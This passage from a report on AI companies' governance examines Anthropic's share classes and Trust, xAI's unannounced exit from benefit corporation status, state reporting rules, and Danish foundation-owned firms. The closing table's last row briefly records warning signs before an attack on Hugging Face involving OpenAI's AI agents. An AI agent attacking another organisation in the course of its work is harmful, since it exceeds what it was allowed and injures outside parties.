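The new share classes affect who can use such a failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. His list of main findings doesn't give the percentage of votes required. To judge how secure the Trust is, an overseer needs to know both that percentage and which votes count. If a hypothetical 75% threshold applied to the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% from Class F and need just under half of the Class A votes. If Class F did not count, they would start with only their own Class A shares, around a tenth of the total.

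There is a reasonable case for letting somebody overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors and a group that became foolish or captured could otherwise stay in power indefinitely. According to Fortune (2026), the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who doubt that mission guardians should be able to defy investors, point out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. OpenAI's investors have no such power over the OpenAI Foundation.

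The Trust is most useful when its trustees disagree with the people running the company. Those people include several founders, and the employees depend on them for their jobs. If company leaders and employees both oppose the trustees over an expensive safety decision, an override would let them win when the Trust's check mattered most. Outside shareholders might well support them.

Class E gives Anthropic's employees a formal vote on some matters, so a dispute could follow known rules. In that respect it improves on what happened at OpenAI, where employees had no vote and got their way by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees lose their vote if they join a competitor, which slightly weakens a threat to leave. But they could still resign together, and the company would still need them.

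### Charities that own shares but cannot vote them

The exhibits include two irrevocable proxies, which let one person vote another's shares and cannot be withdrawn at will. Rijo reports that these give Dario Amodei the votes of two charitable shareholders. The charities keep the financial value of the shares, which is probably what they care about most.

The extra votes make little difference while the founders agree, since Founder LLC already wins the general vote, but they matter more in a deadlock. If, for example, the two charities held 2% of Class A, their shares would normally carry about 1% of the general vote. In a deadlock, the Class F votes would follow Class A, so the charities' shares would carry 2%, cast by one of the seven disagreeing founders. The extra votes would also matter after Class F ended, or if a vote to override the Trust counted Class A shares separately.

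State attorneys general can ask whether the charities got fair value for giving up their votes. But the charities' directors cannot use the shares to press Anthropic on safety if the chief executive holds the votes. The founders have promised to give away most of their equity. If other recipients sign similar proxies, the same question will arise, and large gifts of Anthropic's shares would give charities little influence over the company.

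Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund, which according to Lichtenberg received 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, or about two-fifths of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in December 2026. They carry no votes, so the Fund may benefit the public financially but gives it no control.

According to Bilanz, Anthropic may use the Fund to donate to nonprofits or otherwise support its mission. The second option is broad. A grant to a university for safety research would plainly benefit the public, while a programme that gave schools free access to Claude might benefit the public and also win Anthropic future customers. If the Fund does not publish what it spends and who approved it, outsiders will find it hard to tell these kinds of spending apart. Because the Fund's structure is simple, this opacity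 would come from discretion over how the money is used.

### The blacked-out terms

Securities rules let a company remove terms from a published contract if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material. Anthropic marked each omission with asterisks. According to Rijo, the missing terms include the price of computing equipment, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the computing capacity measures tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which investments convert into shares.

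Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy. If Anthropic published what it pays Broadcom for chips, other suppliers would learn how much they could charge. The Broadcom contract is also fairly informative despite its gaps. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

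The revenue targets affect the mission more directly. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them. If the board held back a model for two months because of a safety concern and Anthropic missed a target as a result, the delay could cost the company far more than two months of sales. The directors can look up the target, and the trustees can ask for it. Shareholders and journalists know that the pressure exists but not whether the company is close to missing a target.

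OpenAI's board learned in 2023 how much power a computing supplier can have without a vote. Anthropic's dependence is easier to see, from its filing, than OpenAI's was then. Rijo also reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and the partners' Class N shares give them no general vote. But neither limit reduces the influence the partners gain by attaching conditions to the money and chips they supply.

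### A structure that relies on the people in it

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted by KSL. The company also wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose. That protection depends on someone enforcing the provisions, a role that the rules for PBCs give to shareholders.

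Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement was among the most interesting governance experiments he had seen. He called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

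When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic said that he would also contribute to its economic research. This makes the boundary between overseeing the company and working with it less clear. Trustees who work with the staff may understand the company better, and they have no shares to protect, but they may become reluctant to confront colleagues whose work they have helped with.

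Mowshowitz worries instead that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and the Trust to run it once enough of them have left. The list of trustees gives his worry some support. In October 2026 the trustees were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one of the five seats empty. None of them had built a career in AI safety research. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, from the drug industry, and Liddell, a former White House official.

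Those people may still be good judges of risk. Running a drug company involves deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, and Stubbs advises the government on national security. An overseer without specialist knowledge can also hire specialists, and Anthropic has given some outside evaluators access to its systems. But generalists often need others to tell them which questions to ask. OpenAI's directors had the same problem when they got their information mainly from the company's managers.

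Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights, discussed the filing with Frazier in the podcast *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). They also discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Voting rules are part of the answer because they can stop outside investors from replacing directors who give up revenue for safety. But they cannot make founders, employees or trustees willing to give it up, and some of the people whom Anthropic has protected from shareholders have very large holdings of their own.

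### Whether publication made the structure understandable

Publication of the filing settled many questions that had been guesswork, but short accounts of it gave different impressions. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) carried a headline saying that seven people would control voting power. A few days earlier, Bilanz had described a Trust that fills the board and can block important decisions. Both descriptions have a basis, but someone who read only one would misjudge who could dismiss the chief executive or pass a shareholder resolution.

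Mowshowitz read the filing closely and complained that much of it was repetitive boilerplate, although he thought the important parts were worth the attention. Most investors will never read it that closely and will rely on analysts, journalists and bloggers, as most people do with any large company. This works tolerably well when the documents are public, because one reader can correct another's mistake. Before the filing, loops could suspect that the voting agreement bound the Trust, but other readers could not have settled the question, however careful they were.

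A simpler structure would not have helped much before the October 2026 filing. If Anthropic had had only Class A and Class T, the trust agreement would still have been private and the size of the supermajority still unknown. Simplicity would help more now, because with only those two classes, the pension fund's 10% of Class A would be 10% of the general vote, and nobody would have to work out how founder deadlocks, employee votes and proxies affect one another. But the founders would lose their protection from investors, so Anthropic would have to decide whether the Trust alone was enough protection.

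Frazier noticed that the prospectus leaves out who decides whether to release a model when managers want to and a director has doubts. Neither publication nor a simpler set of shares would fill that gap.

Anthropic's new status should also make later changes easier to notice, because a listed company generally has to report a charter amendment within four business days. By contrast, the public learned about OpenAI's rising profit cap from the press. Anthropic might not have to report a change to the trust agreement alone, since that may depend on whether its lawyers consider the change important to shareholders.

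## xAI's unannounced exit from benefit corporation status

Of the three AI companies, xAI made its promise in the simplest way, through a statement in its articles of incorporation, the founding document a Nevada company files with the state. xAI had no nonprofit parent or trust. It withdrew the statement in May 2024 without announcing the change, and the news came out 15 months later.

### A promise that lasted about a year

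SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business register, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, with ordinary for-profit articles. According to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), a comparison of AI developers by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, xAI amended those articles in April to become a benefit corporation. The printout, dated April 14, does not list the amendment, so xAI probably filed it in the second half of the month. Later that year, The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported the status, based on a late-November filing.

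xAI's stated purpose, which Gizmodo quoted from the filing, was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the state's law on benefit corporations, uses the same words to define the general benefit that every such company must pursue. xAI had therefore promised the legal minimum. A company may add a more specific aim, such as improving human health, and may give that aim priority. The published accounts of xAI's purpose mention no such aim, and nothing about AI or safety.

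CNBC reported the exit on August 25, 2025, using records from Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises CNBC's article, adds that xAI had failed to deliver the annual reports the law requires. A report is due within 120 days of the end of the company's financial year. If xAI's year ended in December, it may have missed only one report, which was due by April 29, 2024, before it gave up the status in May 2024.

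### Who went on calling xAI a benefit corporation

The old description survived in court papers and in the press:

- On November 14, 2024, six months after the exit, Musk and xAI filed the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI. It calls xAI "a Nevada benefit corporation". Musk declared under penalty of perjury that the facts in it were true to the best of his knowledge, and gave his position as xAI's chief executive as one source of that knowledge.
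- On April 9, 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in their counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI (2025)).
- In May 2025, Fortune listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Project Liberty's *The new trend in tech* (2025) did the same eight days later.
- On May 22, 2025, Musk and xAI repeated the description in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

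The last of these is weaker evidence of a new false statement than it looks. According to a footnote, the lawyers changed almost nothing outside a few of the claims because of a court order, so they carried over the sentence about xAI from the earlier version. MediaPost reported that CNBC thought Musk's attorney seemed unaware of xAI's change of status. The November 2024 complaint is harder to excuse because the chief executive had personally vouched for it. But it ran to more than 100 pages, nearly all about OpenAI, and the mistake may have been careless.

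The description probably made no legal difference, because an ordinary corporation can bring the same competition claims, but it helped xAI's image. The complaint presented xAI as suing so that AI development would proceed safely "for all stakeholders and society at large", and the benefit status made that easier to believe.

More surprisingly, OpenAI repeated the error, even though it had two large law firms working on the case and good reason to embarrass Musk. A search of Nevada's records would have turned up the amendment, but OpenAI's lawyers apparently trusted xAI's account of itself.

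The document that ended xAI's benefit corporation status was short and on file with the state, so neither complexity nor a secret contract can explain why the change went unnoticed. Some people must have known about it, because Nevada requires a shareholder vote before a company can leave the status. But nobody had a duty to tell the public, and outsiders had no particular reason to check a fact they thought they already knew. A simpler structure would not have helped, since there was hardly anything left to simplify. A rule requiring xAI to post a notice on its website would probably have been enough.

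### What the two states make companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law requires less than Nevada law does. The table compares Nevada's law with the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Every shareholder, and the public through the company's website | Stockholders only, unless the company's charter or bylaws require publication |
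| How often | Every year | At least every two years |
| Outside standard | Required, but nobody has to audit the result | Optional |
| Who can sue over the purpose | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of any class of shares, a holder of 5% of a parent company, or anyone named in the articles or bylaws | Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed |
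| Vote needed to leave | Two-thirds of every class of shares | A majority of the outstanding shares |

A Nevada benefit corporation must assess itself against a standard written by an independent body, which must publish its criteria and the weight given to each. The company must explain why it chose that standard, describe what it did for the public and what hindered it, and disclose any ties to the body. The directors must also state whether, in their opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. Signing that statement is awkward after a bad year, but directors who think the year went well can say so without anyone checking their figures.

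The standard has to cover a company's effects on its workers, customers, community and the environment. The law does not require it to cover dangerous AI models. An AI company could publish a respectable report about its electricity use and working conditions that gave readers little idea of whether its models were safe.

In Delaware, a benefit corporation's board sets the objectives, chooses how to measure them, supplies the facts and assesses its own success. Suppose a company's purpose is to develop AI safely, and its board sets an objective of publishing 10 safety papers a year. By publishing 12, the company could truthfully report success even if it released a model its own testers had warned against, because the board's objective didn't cover model releases.

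Delaware's rules also make it hard to find out how many companies comply. If a company sends its statement only to stockholders, a researcher who finds nothing on its website can't tell whether the company broke the law or kept the statement private. Outsiders can check compliance more easily in Nevada, but neither state requires companies to file their reports with a state agency, so no official is likely to notice a missing one.

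Anthropic's directors have the same freedom. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that experts thought the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". For example, she said, competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might tempt Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their own.

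There is little precedent. The Associated Press names three publicly traded benefit corporations: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none has had to decide whether to hold back a product that might be dangerous to the world.

### Who can go to court

xAI's power supply in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of what these laws offer the public. A month after giving up the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines there to power its data centre. According to CNBC's account in MediaPost, xAI and its supplier had promised pollution controls that had not yet appeared. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that applies to every kind of company.

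The old status would have given the neighbours very little legal protection, though the timing of the exit looks bad. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider the local environment, along with six other factors, but they don't have to put it first. A Memphis resident who thought they had ignored it could not have sued them under the benefit law, under which directors owe no duty to the people a company is supposed to benefit. Even a qualified shareholder could not have won damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit. The same limit on who can sue applies to the annual report. Nevada requires companies to publish it, but only insiders and sizeable shareholders can go to court if it is missing.

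Delaware's minimum shareholding for suing over the balance between profit and purpose falls sharply when a very large company goes public. Before Anthropic was listed, stockholders needed 2% of its shares, worth about $28 billion at the offering price. Since the listing, they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each, and several stockholders can pool their holdings to reach that amount. OpenAI is still unlisted, so a group would need about $17 billion of its stock at the March 2026 valuation. If OpenAI goes public, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

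This is an improvement, though ordinary stockholders face no minimum when they sue on a company's behalf over other matters, according to Open Casebook. A stockholder who reaches the threshold is still unlikely to win. A court must accept a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Under the same law, owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. A director with a fortune in Anthropic stock could therefore vote to release a doubtful model and still be protected in court.

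No public official fills the gap, since xAI began as a business and had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

### The vote to leave

In July 2020, Delaware reduced the vote required for a company to give up benefit corporation status from two-thirds of the outstanding stock to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The same reduction applied to companies that wanted to adopt the form. The amendment also removed the special right of stockholders who opposed the change to have a court set a fair price for their shares. The law firm Goodwin thought the changes confirmed Delaware as the friendliest state for such companies (*New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020)). They probably encouraged more companies to try the form, since a company may hesitate to make a promise that it can hardly ever take back, but they also weakened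 the promise.

Nevada's rule is stricter for startups with several classes of shares. If a founder holds 60 million shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 40 million shares with one vote each, the founder has about 94% of the votes. Under Delaware's default rules, that would normally be enough to end the company's benefit corporation status once the board had proposed it. In Nevada, two-thirds of the investors' class would also have to agree, so investors with a little over 13 million shares could block the change. Nevada also gives this vote to shares that normally have no voting rights.

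If xAI followed the law, holders of at least two-thirds of every class of stock approved its exit. This strict rule did not prevent the exit because it gave the veto to investors, who had little reason to use it. They had put in money and could expect the exit to free the company from a few obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic each give a say over such changes to a body that does not own shares for profit. OpenAI needs its Foundation's approval to change the company's mission. At Anthropic, a board with a majority elected by the Trust would first have to approve any proposal to give up benefit corporation status.

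The exit also made xAI's later deals simpler. Nevada requires the same two-thirds votes before a benefit corporation can enter a merger that would end its status or sell nearly all its assets outside the normal course of business. xAI had been an ordinary corporation for months when it absorbed X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and it had no benefit status to lose when it later merged with SpaceX. This does not show that xAI gave up the status to prepare for a merger, but anyone who thought xAI still had it would have expected a safeguard that no longer existed.

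### Protection for directors who want to do good

Defenders of the benefit corporation say the law is meant to protect directors who already want to give up some profit and might be sued by shareholders for it. They say critics are wrong to expect it to let the public force unwilling directors to do the same. Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for stockholders. A benefit corporation lets them weigh social purposes too, as the law firm Akin Gump explained when Delaware adopted the form (*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013)).

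Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the point for the Associated Press with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a benefit corporation, its directors could have considered how the sale would affect its users and public debate.

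The text of both laws supports the defence. They protect directors generously and state that directors owe no duty to the public, which would be strange in laws designed for public enforcement. The protection is also useful, because Anthropic's directors may one day need to turn down a very profitable release, and benefit corporation status should make it harder for shareholders to punish them for it.

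The defence assumes that the directors are willing, but Darryll Jones (2026) doubts that many will be. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* argues that people who must choose between altruism and profit will usually choose profit. This is more a claim about human nature than evidence about companies, and some directors clearly do care about more than money. But benefit corporation status does nothing to keep those directors on the board, and if they leave, their successors can propose dropping it.

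The defence also implies that benefit corporation status is a poor signal to outsiders. If the status exists to settle what shareholders can demand of directors, a company has little need to announce that it has given it up, because the shareholders have just voted on the change. Customers, job applicants and journalists who took the status as a promise to the public have to keep checking the company's filings to know whether it still applies.

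## Danish foundation-owned companies, a similar structure under public rules

In Denmark, a state authority supervises every foundation that controls a business, and such a foundation needs permission to change its purpose. Nevada had no official responsible for detecting such a change when xAI dropped its public purpose. Denmark has about 1,300 of these foundations, according to *Fonde får friere tøjler* (Eisenberg, 2026). *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that they control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations, including the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. As at OpenAI, a body with a fixed purpose and no owners controls a for-profit company. Many of the Danish foundations have operated this way for decades, so researchers can study their record.

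### From the foundation to the listed company

A company's founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation, usually near the end of life, and cannot take it back. The foundation's board normally chooses its own successors, though some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants or let an outside body choose. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

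Large foundations often control their companies through a holding company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, which holds the controlling shares in Novo Nordisk. The Carlsberg Foundation, by contrast, holds its brewery shares directly.

Special voting shares let a foundation keep control after most of the company has been sold. Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, each of which has ten times the votes of the B shares that trade on the stock exchange. The Foundation therefore has 77% of the votes with about 28% of the shares. Unlike the share that Anthropic's Trust holds, the A shares also pay dividends, which help fund the Foundation's grants.

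The company's success is often the first purpose in the foundation's charter. Hansmann and Thomsen quote a typical example from the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint manufacturer. The foundation must first secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies "on a sound business and economic basis", and then it gives some of the profits to charitable causes, preferably maritime ones. A director who makes the paint business thrive is therefore carrying out most of the charter.

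### What the law makes public

The Danish Business Authority keeps a public register with each commercial foundation's charter, annual reports, directors and auditors. According to *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024), the annual report must cover managers' pay, dealings with insiders and the foundation's policy on grants. An outside auditor must approve the accounts, and the authority checks a random sample of the reports. A foundation can sometimes keep its list of grants private.

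Foundations must also say whether they follow a set of governance recommendations. They must publish this statement in their annual report or on their website, according to the standard form used for one such statement, Lauritzen Fonden's *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024). A board may legally choose not to follow a recommendation if it explains why and what it does instead. According to the law firm HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, the authority may ask questions if the reason is poor, and can sometimes order the board to comply.

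The authority can go to court, remove directors who break the law and appoint new ones. It must also approve any decision that might endanger the foundation's existence. The foundation's board, its founder and anyone to whom the charter gives a special interest can sue over losses. Beneficiaries generally cannot, so the Danish public depends on one office, much as Americans depend on an attorney general.

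That office decides only whether a foundation has obeyed the law and its charter. It may not overrule a business decision or dismiss directors for being ineffective. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case in which it had replaced directors, and that foundation had been created to avoid paying creditors.

Denmark changed some of these rules in 2026. Until then, a foundation that wanted a new purpose needed permission from the Business Authority and consent from the Department of Civil Affairs. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, business minister Lidegaard (2026) proposed dropping the consent requirement. The bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), allows a new purpose if the old one has become inappropriate or is impossible or difficult to follow. The board needs permission even if the charter lets it make the change alone. Eisenberg reported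 in September that parliament had passed the law.

The same bill requires foundations to disclose more of their dealings with insiders. From the 2027 financial year, a foundation must report its transactions with directors' parents, children and siblings, and with any business in which a director or the director's spouse owns at least 5%. A contract between a foundation and its director, or a business the director controls, must be in writing, on market terms and approved at a board meeting. An accountant at PwC told Eisenberg that the new disclosure duty could cause confusion and needless bureaucracy. The duty covers only the foundation's own deals, so if the operating company signs a contract with a director's business, readers have to rely on other rules to find out.

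The authority also learns of breaches from auditors, who must report them. The old law made an exception for breaches that the foundation corrected at once. Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde mv* (2025) points out that the new wording removes this exception, so that only trivial breaches may go unreported, although the drafters said they were just clarifying existing practice. Auditors of American charities have no general duty to report breaches to an attorney general.

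### Whether foundation-owned companies last longer

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies since the 1990s. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other Danish companies. It excludes financial firms and very small ones. Its regressions control for size, industry, profitability and other factors, and it separately compares foundation-owned firms with family firms, which also tend to plan for the long term.

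| Measure | Compared with all other firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation) | 3.5 percentage points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds that the firm closes or is absorbed in a given year | About 36% lower | No clear difference |
| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per firm | 0.03 fewer, on weak evidence |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |
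| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

The difference in debt is large. Foundation-owned firms financed 52% of their assets with equity on average, against 42% at other firms, which makes it easier to get through a bad year. The difference in the last row, an index of nine measures of investment, employment and finance, is tiny. Foundation-owned firms did better than other firms mainly on finance and slightly on investment, and they did clearly better than family firms only on finance.

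After a year of losses, the gap in departures disappeared, and managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned firm than a comparable family firm. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that this is because owners who run a company find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

The study estimated that foundation-owned firms had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. But a founder typically sets up a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The study therefore also looked only at firms that had reached 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared, compared with 80% of the rest. This removes some of the bias, but a company that got its foundation at 50 still had to survive until then to be counted as foundation-owned.

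Founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already stable and carries little debt. Thomsen and colleagues accept that causation could partly run in this direction and advise against forcing companies to adopt the structure. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added in a *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a later grant to Thomsen of just over a million kroner, roughly $160,000. This funding doesn't make the numbers wrong, but studies by researchers without it would be welcome.

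Studies usually find that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others. This is surprising because standard theory predicts waste when directors have little at stake, and the foundations' directors earn about $13,000 a year on average, hold no shares and can hardly ever be removed. Hansmann and Thomsen give reasons to treat the finding with caution. Foreign buyers often take over Denmark's most profitable investor-owned companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundations that are short of capital may pick only the best investments and pass up others that would still have been profitable. The average also combines smaller foundation-owned companies, which tend to do worse than their rivals, with larger ones, which tend to do better.

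### Managerial distance

If foundation directors have so little to gain, how well they supervise might depend on how the foundation is organised. Henry Hansmann, whose theory of nonprofits is based on their weaker incentive to cheat, studied this question with Thomsen. An earlier version of their study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, argued that directors who keep some distance from the company's managers come to think like "virtual owners" and judge the company's results more objectively.

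The 2018 version covers 110 companies and their foundations between 2003 and 2008. It gives a point for each of these features:

- No more than two people sit on both boards.
- The company has outside shareholders, and its shares are not listed.
- The company's shares are listed on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
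- The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose.

A company cannot have the second and third features together, so the highest score is five. The measure of success is return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. The average return was 5%. Returns were about 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point on the index, so a company with a score of four would typically earn about 3.3 points more than a company with a score of one.

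Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned a return of 6.4%, against 3.8% for the rest. Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. The average foundation board had six directors, so that means one person, or perhaps two. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average, possibly because their foundations knew too little about the business. The evidence for this is weak, since only 7% of the companies had no shared directors, while 39% had complete overlap.

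Distance may work partly by making it easier to dismiss a chief executive. The odds of a change of chief executive were 1.6 times higher for each additional point on the index, and the link seemed stronger when profits were poor.

It is harder to show that distance raises profit. Profitable companies can more easily afford separate offices and outside directors, so profit might produce distance instead. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. It predicted their returns in 2003 to 2008, while profit in 1998 predicted neither later profit nor a higher index. They also argue that founders had settled these arrangements more or less by accident, through family circumstances and friendships. But one year's profit is a noisy measure, and a capable founder might have left both a good company and a sensible board. When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at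 changes within each company over time, the effect was no longer significant, though this test was weak because the arrangements hardly changed. Most of the separate features were also not significant by themselves, so the study supports distance in general much better than any particular rule about shared directors.

Danish banks, which the study left out of its statistics, are a cautionary example. From 1988, savings associations could turn into listed banks controlled by foundations, and the law required most of each foundation's directors to also sit on its bank's board. Of 17 that converted, six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and an inquiry partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Parliament abolished the overlap requirement in 2011. The crisis also hurt banks with other kinds of owners. Still, anyone could see from the public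 register that the same people sat on both boards, and this had not helped much when the law required the overlap.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the United States. By May 2025, Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in under a year. The company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

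On October 21 the company said that its chair, Helge Lund, and its six other independent directors would also leave. The board and the Foundation could not agree on how much to change: the board had offered to bring in some new directors and keep others for continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. Sørensen, Novo Nordisk's chief executive until the end of 2016, would become chair. He said the old board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. Shareholders elected the new directors on November 14, but the Foundation's 77% of the votes had already decided the result.

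Critics objected that Sørensen would now chair both the Foundation and the company it was supposed to supervise. Hansmann and Thomsen still count boards as separate when they share one director, but counting a shared chair as one director understates the chair's influence. Investors who owned over 70% of the shares could not stop the change, and they lost all the independent directors at once. The Foundation also bore some responsibility for the board it was replacing, since no director could have been elected without its votes.

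The Foundation used its power openly. Shareholders knew who was leaving, who would replace them and roughly why, 24 days before the vote. Novo Nordisk has a foundation, a holding company and two classes of shares, yet it was clear who could dismiss the board. The negotiation was private, but it would have been just as private under a simpler structure. The change of board also lasted, whereas OpenAI's attempt to remove Altman collapsed within days. But the Foundation was trying to make the company more successful, which most employees and investors also wanted, and was not asking them to give up money for a mission.

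### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company could adopt several of these rules without copying the whole structure. It could put the controlling body's charter in a public register, require an outside authority's consent before the purpose changes, and make auditors report breaches to that authority. The research gives some reason to worry about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Its weaker finding about complete separation is relevant to Anthropic's trustees, who have to ask the company for much of their information.

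The full Danish model would be hard to set up in the United States. A 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation avoids that limit because it counts as a public charity. Neither state that reviewed OpenAI's restructuring has an office that is devoted to business-owning foundations and keeps a public register of their charters and accounts.

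The Danish companies are also very different from OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of those in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had belonged to a foundation for more than 50 years. Most of their founders were dead, while the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic still run their companies. The Danish companies sold things like beer, shipping and hearing aids, and directors could look at sales and profits to see whether they were doing what the founder wanted. No such figure measures "benefit of humanity." Danish directors may also behave well partly because everyone in the country's small business community knows them.

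The biggest difficulty is that the studies measured profits and survival, which a working mission lock can reduce. Suppose a foundation made its AI company withhold a dangerous model, and the company lost customers and eventually merged with a competitor. The mission lock would have worked, but the company would appear in the Danish research as one that had low profits and failed to survive. If distance makes directors think like owners, it might make them less willing to accept such a loss. It could still help them resist managers who play down a danger, but nobody has tested that.

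Supporters of foundation ownership claim that it has benefits besides profit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* argues that it improves companies' environmental and social performance, and gives the Spanish infrastructure firm ACS as an example. But a company can have a good environmental and social record without ever having kept a promise that required a large sacrifice.

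## How the hidden facts came out, and who was able to look

When the Novo Nordisk Foundation decided to replace its company's board, shareholders learned of it more than three weeks before the vote. In the American cases, the people who needed an important fact mostly got it late, and often from someone who had no duty to look for it. The table gives one such fact for each case except OpenAI, which has three. There were usually several causes, so choosing a main one is a matter of judgement.

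| Case | Hidden fact | Main cause | Overseer who should have known | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California | What its business was worth, and so what it might owe to charity | Discretion over what counted as a conversion | The state's Department of Corporations | A share sale put a price on the business | One month after the state's approval, but the regulator took another seven to reopen the case |
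| CareFirst | A forecast of job losses from the rival bid had no support in the staff's analysis | Non-disclosure | CareFirst's board | The insurance commissioner's review | More than a year |
| St. David's | Nobody had written the yearly reports on charity care | Non-disclosure | The hospital partnership's board | A tax audit | About two years |
| Kansas City hospitals | HCA had missed its spending deadlines | Discretion over what counted as a commitment | Health Midwest and Missouri's attorney general | The foundation's lawsuit | More than three years from the suit to the first ruling |
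| OpenAI's profit cap | The cap would rise by 20% a year | Non-disclosure | Two attorneys general | A press report, which court documents partly confirmed | About two years from the report to the confirmation |
| OpenAI's board | The release of ChatGPT, by Helen Toner's account | Non-disclosure | The nonprofit's directors | Twitter | The directors learned after the release, and the public heard of the omission 18 months later |
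| OpenAI's AI agents | Warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face | Unclear, because outsiders don't know what managers passed on | The Safety and Security Committee | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | About two months |
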